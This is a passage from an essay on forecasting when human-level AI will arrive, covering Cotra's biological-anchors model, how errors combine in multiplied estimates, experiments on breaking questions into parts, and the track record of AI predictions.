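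McCarthy's objection was stronger than his predictions. In a set of slides, he predicted that neither the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed nor bigger neural networks would produce human-level AI. Bigger networks and far more computing have since produced programs that write software and prove theorems. But in 2002 extra computing would not have helped much, because researchers could not yet train networks more than a few layers deep. They learned how over the following decade. McCarthy was right that progress depended on a new idea, and the hardware graphs did not show when it would come.

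### Three quantities and one graph

Yudkowsky had come to a similar view by 2021. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that the date depends on the computing power available, on how much people know about building AI, and on how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In symbols, human-level AI becomes possible in the first year t when

C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Here C is the available computing power, K is knowledge, and R is the computing power needed to build AI with that knowledge. C rises, and R falls as K grows. If AI is possible, the two lines must eventually meet, so one can predict with some confidence that it will arrive. But forecasters had a graph only of C. The brain's speed does not show how R changes, because it is one point on a different curve, the one for evolution's way of building a mind.

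Yudkowsky compares this to his joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

He also argued that the reasoning behind the brain-speed method would apply equally to energy use, where it clearly fails. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected human-level AI to appear when computers could draw 20 watts, because computers and brains obviously use energy differently. He thought they also use computation differently, and that people find the comparison of computation more convincing only because they know less about it.

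Computing power limited what AI researchers could do in a way that electricity did not, and the commenter Carl Shulman argued that forecasts should put computing power first. The computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing power was the input that had changed most. Some better algorithms also work well only on large machines, and researchers might not have found them without the hardware.

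Chess shows how hard it is to separate the effects of hardware and software. Paul Christiano, who had commissioned tests of old and new programs, reported in the comments that modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000, so by that measure hardware mattered much more. But software matters more if the goal is to play as well as a 2015 program, because extra computing barely improves the old programs at that level. R therefore doesn't fall along a single smooth line, since with old enough methods no amount of computing is enough for some abilities.

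### Cotra's model

In 2021, Yudkowsky criticized a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Her 2020 report built directly on Moravec's and Bostrom's calculations and added the biggest thing they had left out, an estimate of the computation needed to train an AI.

Cotra started from several biological anchors, quantities from nature that might indicate how much computation AI needs. The smallest was the computation one brain performs while growing up, which is 10²⁴ FLOP at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 10⁹ seconds. The largest was all the computation animal brains had performed over the course of evolution, at more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which were based on the computation needed to train a neural network about as large as a brain.

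Yudkowsky describes such a case as 10¹³ rounds of training on a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The formula used for Kimi K2 gives a rough idea of the cost if each round is as short as a single token:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

But an AI that has to plan ahead may need longer rounds, because a developer can't tell whether a plan was good until it has played out. Cotra considered rounds lasting seconds, weeks or years. Stretching a round from a second to a year multiplies the computation required by about 3 × 10⁷, to 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Across all the anchors, her median was about 10³⁵ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude less than that median.

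Cotra then estimated how fast developers would close the gap by spending more money, buying cheaper chips and finding better algorithms. Multiplying the gains from all three gives the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how well people can use it. Her median date for human-level AI was about 2050.

Yudkowsky found Cotra's thirty-year estimate suspicious. The writer Charles Platt had joked that forecasters always put AI thirty years away, and Vernor Vinge had said "within thirty years" in 1993. *How We're Predicting AI* found a similar pattern in 95 earlier predictions, which tended to put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. But Cotra tried to show that her method would also have pointed to about 2050 if applied in earlier years, while a forecaster who simply added thirty years would have given earlier dates.

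His more specific objection concerned the algorithms. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Her model therefore implied that researchers in 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about 50 times as much computation, although they did not yet know how to train deep networks. Yudkowsky also expected somebody to find an approach that needed less computation long before 2050, so he thought her date was probably too late.

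### One growth rate

By 2026 Cotra's date was clearly too late. Scott Alexander looked for the reason in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He drew on a report card that John Crox had published in 2025, which graded a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, against Epoch AI's measurements of what had happened since 2020. Davidson's version added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, and it moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

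Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and chip prices, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. They did not account for longer training runs. Their largest error was on algorithms, which improved threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold they had forecast. Measured in orders of magnitude, this error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth in effective compute.

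Cotra had based her figure mainly on OpenAI's study of image recognition, which found a gain of 1.7-fold a year. She deliberately chose a slower rate because, she reasoned, researchers could aim directly at a simple test like that one but not yet at human-level AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. It is slow where researchers have already found the easy improvements, as with the old image test, and fast at the frontier.

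The effect on the date is easy to work out. At a steady rate, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years, or 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the gap would close in 2042 or 2032. Cotra's date was later than 2042 because she expected spending to slow as training runs took up a larger share of the economy. If she had kept the image study's rate of 1.7 and changed nothing else, the gap would have closed in about 18 years.

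| Growth in computing power | Years lost to a tenfold error | Years to close a gap of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 24 months | 6.6 | 80 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 5 | 60 |
| Doubling every 12 months | 3.3 | 40 |
| 3.6-fold a year | 1.8 | 22 |
| 10.7-fold a year | 1 | 12 |

The middle column shows why the strange anchors had so little effect. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that the estimate barely changes with only the most plausible anchor. Even if 10³⁵ were too high or too low by a factor of 100, the date would move by only two years at the faster rate. The last column shows that the date depends much more on the growth rate, which Cotra had researched least.

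An early critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, complained that Cotra's elaborate model really depended on one or two numbers, and mentioned in passing that its forecast for algorithms came from a single paper. Another, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, pointed out that Cotra had treated the growth rates as fixed values. Using ranges would have made the forecast less certain. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones that later became typical.

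The outcome supports only part of Yudkowsky's critique. He was right that knowledge was the weak point and that the predicted date was too late. But Epoch AI was able to graph one kind of knowledge, the gain from better algorithms, and the model works much better when it includes that measurement. The new approach he expected has not replaced large neural networks. Alexander counts only one notable change of direction since 2020, the move around 2024 to letting models reason at length before answering, and he doubts that it explains the error.

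### Where the dates stand

Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when run with Epoch AI's numbers. Astral Codex Ten puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022. Most people who give much later dates believe that the present approach will stall.

A rough count of progress so far suggests that the two sides disagree about how fast effective compute will grow. Grok 4, in 2025, took about 5,000 times as much training compute as GPT-3, or 3.7 orders of magnitude more. Algorithms improving threefold a year for five years add another 2.4. Developers had therefore covered about six of the twelve orders of magnitude by 2025. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, they will cover the rest by about 2031. If it grows 3.6-fold a year, they will get there in 2036, and if it only doubles every 18 months, in about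 2054.

Growth could well slow down, because developers cannot keep multiplying their spending for long before a single training run costs more than any company can pay. It could also speed up if AI takes over more of the research, which was Davidson's reason for moving the date earlier. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the model's median estimate is that it takes only three years to go from an AI that can do 20 percent of tasks to one that can do all of them.

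All these dates assume that about 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough to produce a human-level AI with the methods of 2020. Developers can measure how fast they are approaching that figure, but they can't check whether it is right until somebody builds a human-level AI. Anyone who thinks the present approach lacks an essential idea is in McCarthy's position and has no growth rate to put into the formula.

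## How reliable estimates built from guessed factors are

Moravec, Mahoney, Eder and Cotra all multiplied guesses, so the error in each guess carried into the product. The product's accuracy depends on how large those errors are, whether they tend to be in the same direction, and whether the writer included every factor that matters.

### How errors combine

Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so errors in a product are easiest to follow in orders of magnitude. Suppose a writer multiplies four factors, each probably right to within a factor of three, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent, some guesses will be too high and others too low, and they will partly cancel. The likely error in the product then grows only with the square root of the number of factors:

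√4 × 0.48 ≈ 0.95 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 9

If all four guesses are too high by a factor of three, nothing cancels:

4 × 0.48 ≈ 1.9 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 80

One person's guesses can easily err in the same direction. Someone who hopes that AI is near may pick a slightly low value for every factor in an estimate of the brain's speed, and each choice will look reasonable by itself.

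When the errors are independent, the worst guess matters far more than the others. If three factors are known to within a factor of 2 and a fourth to within a factor of 100, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 120. Knowing the first three exactly would reduce that only to 100. In Mahoney's calculation for friendliness, the world's population was right to within a factor of 2, and nearly all the uncertainty came from his guess that each person knows 10⁷ bits that no one else knows.

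Some published ranges also look wider than they need to be because they don't account for the factors being independent. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for counting signals comes from multiplying all his low values to get the bottom and all his high values to get the top. Three independent guesses are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. Combining the same inputs with the square-root rule gives a likely range of about 6 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁶.

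### Factors that nobody wrote down

None of these rules covers a factor that the writer forgot. Leaving a factor out has the same effect as setting it to exactly 1 with no uncertainty. The estimate of 500 dentists for a city of a million assumed that every resident goes once a year. If only half of them go, the city needs 250, but nothing in the original calculation shows that a factor is missing.

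Checking the units catches some omissions. If someone estimating the number of dentists forgot the 200 working days in a year, they would divide visits per year by visits per day and notice that the answer wasn't a number of dentists. Checking the units can't catch a missing fraction, because a fraction has no units. The usual remedy is to compare the result with a real count or with an estimate made in a different way, but people estimating when AI would arrive had no real count.

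Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguished "grind", meaning progress that comes from steady work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, usually come out at about the expected time. Insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will solve a famous problem. A hardware-based forecast that AI will arrive when computers reach the brain's speed treats AI as pure grind, which is legitimate only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is necessary. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped this step.

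A forecaster who adds a factor for the difficulty of the software must also estimate its value. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy in 2016, wrote that every such "fudge factor" he had seen seemed to be based on intuition. Adding one at least shows readers where the forecast is uncertain.

### Experiments on breaking up a question

Psychologists have tested whether people estimate better when they break a question into parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, randomly divided 151 people into two groups. One group answered questions directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970, and the other estimated the parts of each question. Estimating the parts gave better answers, especially on subjects that people knew little about.

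In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that the method was less widely useful than this suggested. They expected it to help only when the answer was very large and people were very unsure of it, because people have little feeling for large numbers. (This is the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, not Sotala's co-author Stuart Armstrong.) The 1975 paper accidentally provided an example when a misprint gave the number of cards that listeners had sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Later writers repeated the figure without questioning it, although it would mean more than a dozen cards for every person on Earth.

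MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them ten questions. They randomly assigned people to answer directly or to break the question into parts. They measured each error as a ratio, so an answer half or twice the true value has an error of 2. The table gives the average errors for six of the questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Error when answered directly | Error when answered in parts |
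|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Breaking the question into parts improved the estimates for five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, though two of those improvements were small enough to be chance. People who guessed the number of car accidents directly mostly said between 100,000 and 1.5 million, far below the true figure, while those who worked through the parts were typically within a factor of two. The method made estimates worse for three of the four questions with small answers.

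The average improvement on the large numbers was about fivefold, which is still large. MacGregor and Armstrong described it as about twentyfold because they subtracted one error from the other instead of dividing them.

The question about Argentine immigrants shows how the method can go wrong. People's guesses for each part varied as much as their direct guesses at the answer, so multiplying the parts only added error. Even for the population of the United States, which was one of the parts, the typical guess was off by a factor of two. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that for the method to work, the parts must be easier to estimate than the whole, and their errors should not be strongly correlated.

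Breaking an estimate into parts did little to correct overconfidence. People who did this expected about 33 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but 9 percent were. People who estimated the answer directly expected 39 percent to be that close, and 11 percent were.

The method should help with estimating the brain's speed, because the answer is enormous, nobody has an intuition for it, and anatomists can count some of the parts. But how many FLOP to count for each signal may be no easier to guess than the total. The method suits Mahoney's sum less well, since he had no way to measure how much each person knows that nobody else does. The experiments also used questions about everyday things like cars and wheat, with answers in an almanac, so they can't show how well the method works on minds nobody has built.

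More recently, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues studied groups in more than 1,000 discussions in online text chatrooms. In their first study, with 500 people, groups that broke problems into parts more often made smaller errors. But better groups might have chosen the better method, so in a second study, with 240 people, the researchers assigned the method. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes how half the groups watched a short video telling them to share their initial estimates, while the other half watched one telling them to divide the problem into smaller ones. The groups that divided the problem were more accurate. These results support the way SL4's members argued over one another's factors, at least for questions whose parts somebody in the group knows something about.

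### Why single best guesses mislead

Multiplying good guesses for every factor can still mislead when the question is how likely something is. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed this in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), using another question associated with Fermi: why people see no sign of other civilisations in such a large galaxy. Sandberg and Drexler had already taken part in the debates about AI, Sandberg as a critic of Moravec's estimate and Drexler as the advocate of nanotechnology.

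Astronomers usually use the Drake equation to estimate the expected number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The equation multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation remains detectable. Most people who use it put in one best guess for each factor.

Sandberg and colleagues give a simplified example with nine factors. Each could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely, so the best guess for each is 0.1. Multiplying the best guesses gives the chance that a star has a civilisation:

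0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹

In a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars, that makes 100 civilisations on average. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and an apparently empty sky would be very hard to explain.

But for all we know, every factor could be lower than 0.1. When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from its range and repeated the calculation many times, the galaxy was empty in 21 percent of cases. The average was still 100 civilisations, but most of that came from a minority of very crowded galaxies. In half of the cases, the expected number of civilisations was below about nine.

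They then used realistic ranges for the Drake equation itself. The fraction of planets on which life begins was by far the most uncertain factor, since chemists can't say within many orders of magnitude how often life starts. The average was 27 million civilisations and the median was 0.3. They put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at 52 percent, before taking into account that nobody has seen any aliens. The calculation assumes that the factors are independent, but two plausible kinds of correlation made only a modest difference.

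The same mistake is easy to make with the brain. Suppose the best estimate of its speed is 10¹⁴ operations a second, probably right to within a factor of 30, and a new computer runs at 10¹⁵. The computer is ten times faster than the best estimate requires, but there is still roughly a one-in-four chance that it is too slow to match the brain.

Even when distributions replace guesses, somebody still has to reduce the result to a number. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used distributions to estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by an AI that escapes human control, and got a headline figure of about 1.6 percent. This was a geometric mean, which low values pull down sharply. A commenter objected that this is the wrong way to average over the different worlds people might be living in. If the risk is equally likely to be 50 percent or 0.5 percent, the geometric mean is 5 percent, but the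 chance of catastrophe is about 25 percent. The objection is correct for anyone who wants a single probability to act on, but it doesn't affect Bates's main argument that the whole distribution matters.

### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute had tried to replace single guesses with distributions nearly ten years earlier. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented a website called The Uncertain Future, which helped people work out when they expected human-level AI. They complained that the best-known futurists each described only one scenario. Kurzweil, for example, published detailed predictions without saying how probable they were.

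Visitors to the site drew their answers as curves instead of entering single numbers. They drew one curve for the amount of computation needed to model a brain and another for how long Moore's law would last. A visitor could draw a computation curve that gave some weight to both Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Bostrom's 10¹⁷. Expert opinions appeared beside the questions, so someone who knew about computers but not about nuclear war could use an expert's figure for nuclear war.

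The site's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the problem into four parts: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, what catastrophes might interrupt research, and what enhancements to human brains might speed it up. The program combined the answers into a distribution over dates.

Rayhawk and colleagues reported that for many users, the story they considered most likely turned out to have less than half of the total probability. This is expected when probabilities are multiplied. A story that depends on five independent steps, each 80 percent likely, has only a 33 percent chance of coming true.

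Users could change the numbers but not how the model connected them, so they could not add a factor its makers had overlooked. Distributions also help only with the inputs that have them, and Cotra's later model did not use them for its growth rates.

### The record of AI predictions

Nobody could check the estimates against a finished AI, so Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at how well people had predicted AI before. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a prediction gave a range.

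The predicted dates varied widely, often by 50 years or more. Only 12 of the 55 testable predictions put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death, which gives little support to the popular joke that experts always predict AI just in time to save them from dying. The habit of putting AI about twenty years away was clearer, since about a third of the predictions placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala argued that we should expect experts to predict AI badly, because people develop good judgement on tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, which AI forecasters do not.

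Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their published spreadsheet didn't identify the experts. They had used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, and marked those that rested on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

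When Armstrong compared the groups again, 54 percent of predictions by people working specifically on human-level AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27 percent among other AI researchers and 47 percent among futurists. The groups seem to differ, though the samples are small. The wide spread of dates doesn't depend on the faulty column, and with dates so far apart, most of the predictions must be wrong.

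The 95 predictions are also not fully independent of one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70 percent of a similar collection came from three groups: the first generation of AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. He suspected that Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations had influenced many of the experts, so agreement between expert predictions and hardware trends was weak evidence for either.

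The failed predictions in the collection all expected AI too soon. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated its progress instead. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

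The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. Todd had estimated a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

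Todd traced many of his forecasting errors to the growth rates he assumed. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as small, when it can take about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

Some forecasters did expect too much. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI surpassing people within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace they had described, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent. By Todd's account, that makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also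 right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd's results cover 18 months and mostly concern test scores and revenue, so they are weak evidence about a forecast of human-level AI decades away. But they make it hard to correct AI forecasts with a simple rule. Someone who added a few decades to every date because of the failures before 1990 would have done very badly in 2025.

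### Whether a rough number helps a debate

Defenders of rough estimates argue that an estimate can be useful without being accurate. *Fermi Estimates*, a guide for readers of LessWrong, describes how Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast from the first atomic test passed him, and estimated from their movement that the bomb had a yield of 10 kilotons of TNT. The true figure was 20 kilotons. The guide points out that an estimate within a factor of 10 or 20 is often good enough for a decision.

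They also value the numbers for making an argument easier to attack. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), wanted to move the discussion from philosophy to questions with numerical answers. He guessed that a model able to do many office jobs might need 10 to 100 trillion parameters. A model ten times as large needs about ten times as much text, so it costs about a hundred times as much to train. Starting from GPT-3's training cost of about $5 million, he estimated $50 billion for the smaller model and $5 trillion for the larger.

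Barak's estimate is much easier to correct than a verbal argument that AI would be "too expensive", because a reader can identify exactly which assumption is wrong. He assumed that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but Kimi K2 uses only 3 percent of them. He had already named cheaper ways of training large models as one of the main things to look for.

Critics worry that people will remember a number but forget how it was derived. Hixson, for example, priced a computer cluster using a figure that Yudkowsky had made up. Precise forecasts can also make one future look inevitable. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang makes this objection to *AI 2027*, whose creators stressed their forecasting credentials. She thinks trying to predict AI accurately is counterproductive, because readers come to see the forecast as objective and forget that people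 can still choose a different future.

Muehlhauser sometimes persuaded people that one part of their reasoning about when AI would arrive was wrong, but their dates rarely changed. He concluded that the parts they had discussed might never have produced the dates, and he suspected the same of his own forecasts. If so, the arithmetic did not determine their dates, and arguing about the inputs could not bring two people's dates closer together.

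This doesn't apply equally to everyone in the early debates. Moravec raised his figure for the brain when he changed how he scaled up from the retina, and Yudkowsky moved his date by many years after cutting his hardware estimate. Their conclusions did depend on their inputs, but this also meant that a weak argument could move them a long way. Writing down the calculation is most useful when the writer is willing to change the answer and readers can see every factor.

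Even an honest calculation may be too imprecise to be of much use. In 2003 LaTorra complained that Eder's inputs were too uncertain to narrow down the date of the Singularity, and he was largely right. The thousandfold range that Eder allowed for the brain's speed accounts for all 15 years between his earliest and latest dates. AI Impacts has since collected published estimates of that speed ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that range spreads the date over 80 years.

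LaTorra preferred to look at what computers could already do. He pointed to an article in that month's *Scientific American* about a machine with 1,000 Pentium chips that bred and selected electronic circuits in software. The method had reproduced 15 patented inventions and produced at least one new design, which its makers were trying to patent. LaTorra thought this supported his view that people would quickly put the new machines to use, but he gave no date.
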